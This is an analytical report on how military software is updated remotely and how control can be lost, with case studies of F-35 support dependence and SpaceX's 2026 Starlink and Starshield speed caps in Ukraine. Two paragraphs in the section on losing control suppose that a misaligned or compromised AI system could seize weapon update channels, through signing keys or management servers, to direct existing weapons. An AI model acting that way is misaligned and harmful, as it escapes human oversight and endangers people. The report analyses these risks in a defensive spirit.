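# Remote software dependence in military systems and the risk of losing human control

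## How military software is changed from a distance, and what losing control means

Remote software dependence is the reliance of a weapon, or of the network that commands it, on software, data and communication links that someone far from the fighting can change or withhold. It developed gradually. Armed forces put computers into weapons to improve them and reduce crew sizes, then had to keep updating the software to fix faults and keep up with changes in enemy radars and jammers. The supplier of these updates can also send a harmful one or withhold them, as can an intruder who gets into the update channel.

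Computers now run nearly every function of American weapons. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a study by the US Congress's auditing office, the GAO, gives examples such as switching a system on and off, targeting a missile, flying an aircraft and keeping the pilot's oxygen steady. Many weapons also depend on outside systems for navigation and orders, so an attacker can disrupt a mission without attacking the weapon itself.

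### What software a weapon contains

Firmware, the lowest level of software, is stored in a device's own hardware and runs its basic functions. It survives a loss of power. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), published by the US government's standards institute, NIST, notes that owners may update firmware rarely or never. The operating software sits above it and processes sensor data, drives the displays and releases weapons. In aviation, this layer is called the operational flight program, even where it runs only one piece of equipment.

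A mission data file is the library of threats and signals that a combat aircraft uses to recognise what its sensors detect. An aircraft with an old file flies normally, but it may fail to identify a radar that the enemy has since modified. A false entry would be worse, because it could make a hostile radar look harmless.

Machine learning has added another kind of file, which holds a trained model's "weights", the numbers it uses instead of hand-written rules. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* describes how data from warships with the Aegis combat system goes to the company's AI centre, where specialists use it to update the weights that help the radar tell real threats from other tracks. The company says AI has cut this job from weeks to hours. Engineers cannot read a file of weights entry by entry, as they can a threat library.

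These layers change at different speeds. General John Lamontagne, the US Air Force's vice chief of staff, said in June 2026 that the service would like to further separate flight-safety software from mission software, so that a radar's software can be updated without grounding the aircraft. Older aircraft sometimes wait 18 months between updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft*.

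### The path of an update

The update channel is the whole path by which new software or data reaches a fielded system, such as the equipment that protects an Army helicopter from missiles. Updates can arrive by network, satellite or a technician's loading device.

Fox (2024), in *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team*, describes the office of about 183 people in Maryland that reprograms all of the US Army's electronic warfare systems. The process starts when intelligence agencies tell the team about a new threat, including which weapons a country has and what their signals look like. The team considers what the Army's own equipment can detect and counter, decides on a response, and then writes the software.

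A build computer has to turn source code, whether written by Army or vendor programmers, into a file that the equipment can run. cloud.mil's *CI/CD Pipeline*, from a US defence cloud office, describes a chain of tools that builds, tests, releases and delivers software with minimal human intervention. Anyone who tampers with the build computer has a large advantage, because every later stage treats its output as genuine.

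The update is then signed with a signing key, a secret code that marks it as genuine so that a device will accept it. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the roles. A developer submits the finished file to a signer, who may belong to the same organisation. The signer checks that the developer is authorised to request a signature, then uses the secret key to compute one from the file. Some organisations require two or more people to approve. The device holds a matching public key, installed in advance, which it can use to test the signature but not to produce one. If anybody alters the file on the way, the test fails.

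A valid signature therefore shows who held the key and that the file arrived unchanged, but not whether the file is safe. Cooper and colleagues list key theft and the signing of malicious code among the main threats, and warned in 2018 that many products were still unsigned.

The signed file then has to reach the unit, often by way of a classified network. For years that meant copying the file to a compact disc and carrying it between networks. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's network agency has now approved a guarded electronic link, built by Amazon Web Services, for moving software between them. Delivery to units was even slower during the 1991 Gulf War, when engineers wrote the new software in New Jersey, flew to each aviation unit in the theatre and loaded it onto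 one helicopter at a time. Soldiers now download updates from a secure portal and install them when they choose, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team Program Office 25 Yrs. & Beyond* (2017).

Loading software can still be a physical job. *Operational Flight Program/Mission Data File Uploading Procedures*, a manual for the Army's Chinook helicopter, assigns it to two avionics mechanics. They check the version numbers against the unit's documents or with the officer responsible for the aircraft's protective equipment. They connect a portable loader by cable to a port in the cabin, power up the aircraft and pull the circuit breakers that feed the flare dispenser's firing charges. When the upload ends, the loader displays an option to verify it, and the manual instructs them to select Yes. If that step compares the loaded copy with the original, as such steps usually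 do, it catches a bad copy but not an error that was already in the file when it left the laboratory.

If the equipment checks signatures, it does the final check itself. It uses a stored public key to verify the file's signature and installs the new version if the signature is valid. From then on, the new software determines how the equipment behaves, even if the crew believe they have loaded something else.

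Other ways of delivering updates need far fewer people. In a test over Nevada, an F-16 fighter received a new mission data file in flight. Air Force Reserve Command's *F-16 receives in-flight software update during recent flight test* calls this a first for the aircraft's electronic warfare system. FlightGlobal reported that the file came over a satellite link from 86 nautical miles away and that the jet's display software loaded it into the countermeasures processor. The US Navy has gone beyond testing. In Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, senior civilian Navy officials James Day and Justin Fanelli write that over-the-air updates, once confined to email and office systems, now reach radar, sonar and weapons on ships at sea.

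Militaries have good reasons to update software quickly. Day and Fanelli argue that an advantage in sensors or jamming can vanish within weeks, sometimes hours. Ships in the Red Sea used a rapid feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to get changes, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). Taylor (2026) reports in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* that during the war the Navy sent improvements to ships already deployed, and that the admiral in charge of its combat systems credited automated testing for part of the speed.

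As updates get faster, more systems also tend to depend on the same management tool or the same software. A management server is a computer that configures, updates or authorises many devices remotely, and even a tablet can now do some of this. The head of Defense Unicorns, a software company, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its product lets one person manage the software on 35 different weapon systems from an Android application; earlier methods needed a separate loader for each. At sea, Lockheed Martin (2026) has begun delivering versions of a common combat system meant for the whole fleet, on a six-month cycle. A fault or hostile change in a shared version could reach many ships at once.

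### A command system on remote servers

When a command system runs in a data centre, no one has to load its software at the posts where people use it. The US Air Force has delivered its cloud-based command and control system, CBC2, to every air defence sector of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024). Its contractor, SAIC, says in *Air Force Cloud-Based Command and Control Takes Flight* that the system runs on Amazon Web Services and combines more than 800 radar feeds. NORAD says the system also applies machine learning to the data it shows commanders.

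When engineers replace the software on those servers, every sector that uses them gets the new version. In fiscal 2024 the Air Force released a new version every quarter. That same year, its test centre postponed an assessment of CBC2 under operational conditions because the software was immature, according to *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. The delay shows that a system can be in wide use before independent testers have established how well it works, though it is not a sign of sabotage.

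CBC2 informs people and leaves the decisions to them, but a commander who decides based on false information has still lost an important part of control. In *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, published on Schneier on Security, security specialists Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler recall the Israeli raid on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Many observers believe that a cyberattack beforehand left Syrian radar screens showing no threat while the bombers passed overhead. If so, the air defence crews still had full authority to fire but could not see the bombers on their radar.

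### Human control and three ways to lose it

Human control over a military system means that authorised people can decide whether it uses force, stop it, and return it to a known state. A crew may keep one of these powers and lose another. For example, sailors might be able to shut down a faulty missile battery but not restore the software version that worked.

A military can lose control of a weapon when someone withholds support for it. A vendor might stop sending updates, or an ally might stop supplying mission data, as the United States could do to foreign operators of the F-35 fighter. The weapon itself is unchanged, but it may stop at once if it needs a live link. Otherwise it keeps working and becomes less useful as its data ages. A supplier can do this without a kill switch, which is a built-in means of disabling a system remotely, although people often use that term for withheld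 support too. An enemy can produce the same result by jamming the link or wrecking the supplier's servers.

Commanders can also lose control of a system when someone authorised to change its behaviour does so. The vendor, an allied software laboratory or the owner's own government can send a properly signed update that restricts where a weapon works or changes what it treats as a target. The signature check does not stop such an update, because it is designed to accept updates from these parties. Most authorised changes are ordinary maintenance. A change causes a loss of control when the people who command the weapon did not agree to it and cannot reverse it.

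An intruder may also seize the update channel, for example by stealing a signing key, breaking into a management server or infecting a technician's loader. GAO reviewed security tests from 2012 to 2017 in which testers with fairly simple tools took control of US weapon systems and went largely unnoticed, helped by poor passwords and unencrypted communications. The systems were still in development, and some of the holes might have been closed before fielding, but the tests are strong evidence that designers had not made seizure difficult. According to the essay in Schneier on Security, the usual result will be guns that switch off and stay off, and only rarely guns that turn against their owners. That is a sensible judgement, because almost any serious fault will stop a machine, while steering it to a chosen target takes detailed knowledge of how it works.

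An AI system could take any of these routes. If a vendor used one to write or send updates, it would be an entitled party with access to valid signatures. An AI acting from outside would be an intruder. The AI might be compromised, meaning that an outsider or insider has altered it or secretly directs it, so a human enemy is behind it. Or it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

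The way military software is updated matters to AI risk because an AI system could gain military force without building weapons if it could direct existing ones. States have already paid for the missiles, the drones and the networks that join them, and the channel used to update their software is one way to gain access. It is less clear how much force an AI system could gain this way, since most weapons still need people to fuel, arm and move them.

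### Five questions about any system

How exposed a particular weapon or network is depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **Who can change or withhold the software or link?** The answer takes in the vendor and the ally, but also whoever runs the satellite, holds the signing key or administers the management server.

2. **How does the device check a change?** It may test a signature, or it may accept whatever a mechanic plugs in. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks, is no substitute for a check. GAO points out that USB devices and compact discs can still carry an attack across, and a portable loader could do the same.

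3. **How long does it work when cut off?** A device with settled firmware may run for years, while a remotely piloted drone may lose its usefulness in seconds. Much depends on whether the owner can practise version pinning, which means keeping a system on a chosen software version until the owner decides to change it. Pinning keeps out unwanted changes, at the price of leaving known faults unrepaired.

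4. **What does it do when cut off?** A well-prepared force has a degraded mode, a planned way of operating when networks, satellites or software services are lost or distrusted. For an uncrewed system the answer lies in its lost-link behaviour, meaning what it is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator: circle, fly home, land, or carry on with the attack.

5. **Can its operators notice a bad change and undo it?** Undoing it calls for rollback, the return of a system to an earlier software version that is known to work, and so for a trusted copy and a way to load it without the supplier's help. Noticing it may be harder. Army users send Fox's reprogramming team reports of anomalies, which works for faults that show up in daily use. A change that stayed dormant until a particular target or date came up would give them nothing to report. Sablak (2025), in *Where Does the Cyber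 Arms Race Lead*, cites a warning by four US agencies of a "software understanding gap" between what manufacturers build and what its operators can comprehend, and adds that no test programme can cover every scenario.

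## The F-35 and its dependence on US software and mission data

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. More than 1,100 were in service with 16 armed forces by March 2025, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025). Nearly all of them depend on a maintenance network that runs through American-controlled servers and on mission data files that specialists prepare in the United States. A foreign air force that owns its jets and trains its own pilots can still be unable to provide the network or the files itself.

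### The maintenance network

Squadrons run the F-35 through the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), a network of ground computers. ALIS tracks the condition of each part on each aircraft. Crews use it to plan missions, record repairs and order spares, tasks that require several separate systems for older aircraft. New software and mission data also reach almost every F-35 through ALIS or its successor (Trevithick, 2026, *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*).

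Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35* (2016) describes three levels of server. Each squadron's server sends data to a national server, and the national servers send data to a single global hub, which processes orders for spares and analyzes reliability trends. The data travels over encrypted military links, not the public internet.

The Aviationist points out that neither ALIS nor its successor connects to the jet's operational controls. However, ALIS records do affect whether an aircraft may take off. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that missing or inaccurate data sometimes caused ALIS to ground aircraft that were ready to fly. Those groundings came from faults rather than attacks, but someone who could falsify the records could presumably ground jets in the same way, at least until a commander noticed and overruled the system.

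### How long a squadron can work offline

The most commonly quoted figure, 30 days, dates from 2016, when Dave Scott, then a Lockheed Martin vice president, told Defense News that a squadron could operate and store its data for about that long before it had to reconnect to the national server. The Pentagon gave GAO a similar estimate for the whole fleet, with maintainers tracking their work offline. Both estimates concern record-keeping, not a timer that would stop the aircraft after 30 days.

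GAO reported at the time that the national servers and the global hub had no backup, and that users feared a failure at either level could take the entire fleet offline. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that manages the aircraft for all its users, said there was "absolutely" no truth in the idea that a lost connection could ground the fleet. General Ellen Pawlikowski of the US Air Force compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. Her crews could refuel an F-35, fly it and replace a broken part from the shelf without a connection, but they eventually had to report the used part through ALIS so that the supply chain would replace it.

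Bogdan and Pawlikowski were probably right about the first days without ALIS, and GAO was probably right about the later ones. In 2016, GAO reported that program officials themselves accepted that the jet could not fly as often as intended without a fully working ALIS.

Testers have since tried it, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. They disconnected a squadron's server from the flight line in August 2023 and from the national server in July and August 2024. DOT&E was still analysing the data when it described the tests, and its next annual report, *F-35 Lightning II*, contains no results. The public still has only an estimate from the company that built the system and the department that bought it.

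### The slow move to ODIN

The Pentagon began upgrading ALIS in January 2020 and is turning it into the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. The program office first planned to move all the old software onto new hardware in a single update, but it now moves a few functions at a time, in releases six months apart. As of late 2024, it planned a release for early 2026 that would make the system work better when disconnected, and another for the summer of 2026. In its April 2026 notes, GAO still treated the changeover as unfinished. According to those notes, the Pentagon had by then set up a way to measure the network's performance, as GAO recommended in 2014, and its effect on the fleet's readiness, as GAO asked in 2020.

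Security testing of the F-35 has fallen behind schedule. DOT&E planned nine cyber test events for fiscal 2025, but testers carried out only three, mainly because the test team had lost so many people. They could use only permanently grounded aircraft that engineers also needed for software development, so they could not attempt the more disruptive attacks. Testers found further weaknesses, though the program had fixed many earlier ones.

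Spare parts are the more pressing problem, even for squadrons with full American support. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44 percent of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67 percent in 2021. They could perform all their missions only 25 percent of the time. Air Force officials blamed scarce parts, corrosion work and new jets that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late. Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 aircraft with upgraded computers by the end of September 2025, and according to DOT&E none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat.

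Foreign owners draw on the same shared supply of parts, so an air force that lost access would have few spares to fall back on. It would also lack some of the technical data needed for repairs. Even the US government does not have all of this data, so US maintainers cannot repair some corrosion without a contractor's help. Lockheed Martin and its suppliers therefore hold some of the leverage over an F-35 fleet, and Washington has that part only indirectly.

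### How specialists make a mission data file

Work on a mission data file starts with signals that sensors on the F-35 and other aircraft record in flight. After the aircraft land, the recordings go to reprogramming centres in the United States. Colonel Larry Fenner, commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* that engineers there work out what has changed and whether it warrants an update. If it does, they revise the file to include the new information and other intelligence.

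They then test it in a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes how simulators feed imitation threats to the aircraft's real electronic warfare equipment while a master computer runs the scenario. Staff watch the cockpit screen to see what a pilot would see. Once the file passes, a specialist encrypts and packages it for delivery.

This used to happen once or twice a year. In 2017 DOT&E expected a fully verified set of mission data files for a new software version to take 12 to 15 months. Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025) gives three months as the normal time for a file and describes how a team finished one in six weeks. The US Navy had sent the carrier Abraham Lincoln to the Middle East earlier than planned, with a Marine F-35 squadron aboard. The file held more than 100 intelligence updates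 and design features. It arrived two weeks after the squadron did, so the Marines presumably used older data until then.

The Air Force wants much faster updates. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* describes a plan to send them within hours of a jet detecting a new radar signal. Fenner was looking for software that would pick out unfamiliar signals automatically, first at the reprogramming centres and later aboard the aircraft. He had seen promising tools but was not yet convinced by any.

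### Who may make and test the files

One squadron at Eglin makes the mission data files for all the American services. In 2016 the Air Force set up a separate organisation for allies, who pay for it. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC* lists three laboratories. In one, 40 British and 20 Australian personnel work beside 30 Americans. Another has eight Italians, seven Norwegians and 35 Americans. The third serves every other customer and has an all-American staff of 40. In May 2026 the Air Force replaced this organisation with the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026). Mid Bay News' *Why Eglin’s New Warfare Squadron Matters Worldwide* (2026) reports that some allies still place their own people in the production process, while others receive finished files.

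American policy forbids these countries to run independent tests outside the continental United States. It also reserves certain functions for US citizens to protect American technology. Italian officers, for example, first came to Eglin in 2017 and later produced their own file, but they had to do so in Florida because the policy requires development on American soil. They planned to load the file onto Italian jets and try it in the field. The policy therefore seems to let a country use and assess a file at home, but not build the means of making one there.

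TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reproduces posts in which the aviation writer Bill Sweetman recalls that Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and that the United States refused for good in 2009. The British specialists who produce the mission data files now belong to No. 80 Squadron, a joint unit with the Australians. According to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton said while head of the Royal Air Force that the F-35's war-fighting capability in Europe and the Indo-Pacific depends on these specialists.

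TWZ reports that Israel alone has negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and carry out the heaviest maintenance at home. It still needs parts from abroad. It may also be less independent in mission data than people usually assume, since the 350th Wing and Mid Bay News both list Israel among the customers that Eglin supports.

### What an old file costs in combat

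An F-35 is designed to find enemies while sending out as few signals as possible. It does this by comparing the faint emissions it picks up with known ones in its mission data. It uses the same data to plot what pilots call the blue line, the route on which enemy defences are least likely to detect it.

With an old file, the blue line may therefore avoid the defences in the library but pass through one that is missing from it. A stale file might matter little against a country with old air defences that seldom change, but Sweetman argues that updates have to be rapid and frequent in a serious conflict.

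Because so much of the work is done at Eglin, the laboratories there are an obvious target for anyone who wants to plant a false entry. DOT&E's testers began attacking the US laboratory's systems in fiscal 2024 to look for weaknesses. Pilots also check the file by reviewing their recordings after each flight and reporting on how it performed. They would probably notice if it mislabelled a familiar radar, but they could hardly notice if it hid a radar that nobody had switched on yet.

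Ordinary software faults sometimes force pilots to reset the jet's mission systems in flight, and ALIS cannot log these resets automatically. In 2024 only the contractor had tools that could identify them, so an air force looking for a pattern of odd behaviour would have had to ask the company for the evidence.

### The kill-switch dispute

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and newspapers across Europe began asking whether Washington could switch off European countries' F-35s. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jet from outside and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in self-defence. Lockheed Martin referred reporters to the Belgian and Swiss statements. On 18 March the F-35 Joint Program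 Office denied outright that a kill switch exists.

All of them had an interest in saying so, since they were selling the aircraft, managing it or defending a decision to buy it. A buyer may also have no good way to check. Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told parliament in 2025 that he knew of no software locks or geographical limits on American weapons in Dutch service. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, he also said that the ministry would need a costly licence to get the source code of such systems, that American law restricts access to it, and that his staff mostly lacked the skill to maintain it. An assurance made without reading the code is weaker evidence. But those who believe there is a kill switch have produced no evidence of one, and an American government that used it would ruin the export market for its aircraft.

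TWZ accepted the denials but argued that they missed the point, because the United States could disable a foreign fleet by ending support for it. Export rules keep many of the jet's electronic boxes sealed, so owners must send them to designated facilities for repair, and nobody in the owner's country knows how to do the work. The stealth coating also needs specialised equipment. A country on its own could keep some aircraft flying for a while by stripping parts from the others, but their mission data would become outdated.

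Neither TWZ nor The Aviationist specified how long an F-35 fleet could keep operating without American support. TWZ expected a fleet to become unusable soon, while The Aviationist stressed that the jets would remain flyable but become far more complex to maintain. In 2025, Dutch members of parliament asked how long stocks of parts would cover a gap in American support. According to the record published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the ministry replied that it set its stocks according to years of experience with suppliers, but it named no period. Given how many American jets are already waiting for parts, it seems a fair guess that the number of usable jets would decline over weeks or a few months. That is still far slower than the loss of a satellite service, which a provider can cut off at once.

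In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defence system, and withheld aircraft that Turkey had paid for. This shows that the US is willing to expel a partner. Turkey had no operational F-35 fleet, however, so its case does not show how fast a working fleet would decline without US support.

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the London think tank RUSI, thought the argument too narrow. He wrote that mission data is not a country's main problem if it also relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, surveillance and munitions. He is right that ending the F-35's dependence on the United States would not by itself enable most European air forces to fight alone. But for an ally worried about pressure from Washington, these are further things the United States could withhold.

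A quicker route might be through ALIS or ODIN, which TWZ has warned an attacker could use to feed in false information or disrupt some F-35 operations. TWZ noted that the United States might in theory do the same to an ally. This may not be feasible, and it would breach US contracts and could endanger the rest of the fleet. Several countries have paid for firewalls that protect their secret national data, but Americans still do the work itself.

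### The claim that an owner could jailbreak the jet

In a February 2026 podcast, Tuinman was asked about the jet's independence from the United States and said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". He gave no details, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) noted that outsiders cannot verify the claim. Trevithick thought Tuinman might have been speaking figuratively. Members of parliament asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible and whether the purchase contracts allowed it. Answering one set of questions in March, the Dutch Ministry of Defence described the remark as a reaction in a conversation.

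Jailbreaking a phone means making it run software that its manufacturer has not approved. If a device checks signatures, this requires stealing the signing key, replacing the public key stored inside or finding a flaw in the check. The Dutch would have one advantage over a remote intruder in jailbreaking their F-35s, because the aircraft are in their own hangars and they can take as long as they like. But they would have to open sealed boxes that they do not know how to repair. A state with good engineers might still succeed. It would not need to jailbreak the aircraft if it had a national signing key, agreed at the time of purchase.

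Once the software loads, somebody has to establish that the jet is safe to fly and still fights properly. This has been difficult even for Lockheed Martin, which has the source code, the test aircraft and the laboratories. The company planned three test versions of a recent F-35 software update and needed at least 13. The update had still not reached the squadrons more than 45 months after the first test flight. Many of the faults that DOT&E's testers reported in fiscal 2025 were in functions that had worked in earlier versions. A Dutch team would begin without the source code, and American policy would forbid it to run its own tests in Europe.

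Jailbreaking the software would not give an owner spare parts or fresh mission data. Trevithick adds that it could bring legal action from Lockheed Martin and lead Washington to cut off supplies, if it had not already done so, which would soon ground the modified jets. A jailbreak might let an owner load its own mission data or repair a fault that Washington would not, but it would be really useful only to a country that had already stockpiled parts and built a reprogramming laboratory.

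Tuinman made a better argument in the same interview, which attracted less attention. He said that even without further updates, the F-35 would still be a better aircraft than other fighters. He was in effect describing version pinning, and recent experience supports him up to a point. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported that American F-35s were flying missions over Iran in March 2026 although the program had delivered no new combat capability the year before. The jet can evidently fight with operating software that has not advanced for a year. But those squadrons had American mission data and the American supply chain, which a country that had fallen out with Washington would not have.

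### What buyers did next

The dispute has changed what governments say about the F-35 more than what they buy. Portugal, which had not ordered the jet, said in March 2025 that the United States might limit how allies could use and maintain it. Canada, with 88 on order, began looking at alternatives the same month, and its review was still in the news in February 2026. Trevithick attributes the review to trade disputes and other quarrels with Washington, so the kill-switch rumour was at most a contributing cause.

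Canada has nevertheless begun to take its jets. D'Urso (2026) reports in *Canada Receives Its First Two CF-35A Fighters at Luke Air Force Base* that the first two arrived in October 2026 at the Arizona base, where Canadian crews will train on them. It is still unclear how many of the 88 Canada will accept. The Netherlands has no other fighter, and Bronk estimated in 2025 that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* that the Pentagon, the largest customer, agreed with Lockheed Martin in October 2026 on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more jets, which still needs approval and money from Congress.

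Governments that keep their F-35 orders accept that Washington could degrade their fleets over weeks or months by withholding parts and data. There is no public evidence that anyone in the United States could control the aircraft in flight.

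## Remote limits on Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots steer many of their drones over satellite links, and a drone flown this way may be lost seconds after its link drops. By comparison, a foreign air force cut off from American support could probably keep some of its F-35s flying for weeks. Elon Musk's company SpaceX provides the links through Starlink, its satellite internet service, and Starshield, its military service. In October 2026 Ukrainian units that had received no warning found that the link failed whenever a drone flew fast. Their government has still not established who decided on this limit.

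### How a provider limits a terminal

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna that soldiers can set on the ground or fix to a drone, and it is useless without SpaceX's network. To keep a moving terminal connected, the network has to identify the terminal and track its position, which also reveals its speed. SpaceX can therefore set rules on its own computers to refuse service inside a chosen area, above a chosen speed, or to any terminal missing from a list. It can also combine these rules, for example by applying a speed limit over one part of a country and only to certain accounts.

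The usual safeguards for software updates do not help because the drone itself does not change. It receives no new file whose signature it could check, and its owner has no earlier version to restore. In the first section's terms, the provider is withholding support, but so selectively that a speed limit over one region works much like a rule about where and how Ukraine may use its own weapons.

SpaceX developed Starshield for governments, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer. Starshield relies on Starlink's satellites, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Ukrainian drones carry Starlink terminals with Starshield, sometimes called the "military package", activated. In The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), the spaceflight commentator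 Georgy Trishkin says that in 2025 ordinary Starlink stopped working on drones flying faster than 160 km/h, while Starshield kept working.

Journalists disagree about whether Ukraine uses Starlink or Starshield for drones that shoot down other drones. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports that these drones use Starlink and attack drones use Starshield. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that pilots use Starshield for both. The difference matters because SpaceX sets the terms for Starlink, whereas Musk says the US government owns and controls Starshield.

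### Interruptions in 2022 and 2025

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered SpaceX staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. According to its sources, staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and troops lost contact with each other and their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report was right, the public did not learn who had given the order until nearly three years later.

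On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, blamed the failure of internal software that runs the core of the network. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the service was down along the entire front. A soldier could not have told from a dead terminal whether the service had been shut off deliberately. Reports of failures worldwide showed that the outage was not aimed at Ukraine, but a limit that applied only in Ukraine would produce no such reports.

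### The limits Ukraine asked for

By January 2026 Russian forces were using Starlink too. *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026) describes how they imported terminals through third countries, activated them on accounts registered outside Russia and fitted them to attack drones. An operator in a safe area could then steer a drone by live video. Russia's own satellite system, Gonets, sends about 19.2 kilobits per second, which is enough for text messages but not live video. There is evidence that drones of this kind hit a passenger train in Kharkiv region on 27 January, killing six people.

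Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said on 29 January that his team had contacted SpaceX. Within days, SpaceX imposed a speed limit of about 75 km/h on Starlink terminals. Russian attack drones usually fly faster than that, so their operators lost control of them.

A speed limit is crude, because the network can measure how fast a terminal is moving but not which side is using it. Ukraine's defence ministry therefore began working with SpaceX on a "white list" of approved terminals, and SpaceX would disconnect all the others. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* explains that civilians could register at local government offices and companies could register online. Army units had a separate secure channel and did not have to disclose their account details. Officials said there were more than 50,000 terminals in the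 country. The ministry said even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly.

These measures served Ukraine well, but they also showed how much it depended on SpaceX. The ministry could ask for a speed limit and supply the names for a list, but only SpaceX could apply or lift either one. Lapaiev warned in February that Ukraine relied on a single private provider and had no real alternative. By the autumn, Ukrainian forces were using Starshield to fly much faster drones, so the limit evidently did not apply to them, though that exemption was also a setting on computers Ukraine did not control.

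### The October cap and its return

The failures began on the night of 13 to 14 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* that moving terminals lost their connection at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. On 15 October a defence ministry official said the links worked in motion again, but only up to 160 km/h. The lowest reported speed, 72 km/h, is close to the February limit, so some terminals may have fallen back to the civilian rules when they lost the military package, though nobody has confirmed this.

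President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine sent vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries for speed tests, and that the terminals worked normally there. Defective terminals would have had the same problems abroad, so the result suggests that the cause depended on location, though it does not show who was responsible.

The Wall Street Journal cited officials from both countries as saying that the service improved on 22 October. A day later, Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims, defence officials say* (2026) reported that disruption was continuing, although President Trump had said the restrictions were gone. Full speed returned on the night of 23–24 October, and the defence ministry then recorded stable links at speeds above 400 km/h.

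The respite lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November Zelensky said that Ukraine had recorded major disruptions for several days, again with a limit of 161 km/h, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*. As of 27 November, Starshield worked normally over territory that Ukraine held, but the limits remained over land that Russia occupied, h.ua's *Зеленський* (2026) reported. Zelensky spoke of "positive signals" from Washington, but on 2 December Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, still described a cap over occupied territory.

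### Lost interceptors and cancelled strikes

The effect was most visible on interceptor drones, which pilots fly into incoming attack drones. Newer Russian attack drones have jet engines and fly at about 400 km/h. Zelensky said that interceptors lost their link above 161 km/h. A pilot who has to stay below that speed cannot catch a jet drone from behind and can at best wait in its path.

The cap came back just as Russia was using many more jet-powered drones. Cook quotes Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, as saying that Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 of them in November, twelve times as many as in August. Even a cap that applies only over occupied land hurts air defence, because interceptors cannot meet the drones early. Zelensky blamed the cap for successful attacks on electrical substations, and said Ukrainian forces often brought the drones down too late, after they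 had reached power plants and other infrastructure.

Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps said that one of its attack drone pilots lost the Starlink connection for 10 to 20 seconds when the drone was flying at only 110 to 120 km/h. Slower drones were harder to launch and easier for Russian air defences to hit, and the unit cancelled some missions. Another unit had to stop using its Hornet strike drones. In some of its attacks, a single drone with a Starlink terminal relayed signals to the others, so one lost connection could stop the whole group.

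That commander compared the cap to a nuclear strike, which was surely an exaggeration. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more. Both men may have been describing their own units accurately, since a unit that uses Starlink mainly for messages and data would hardly notice a speed limit on drones.

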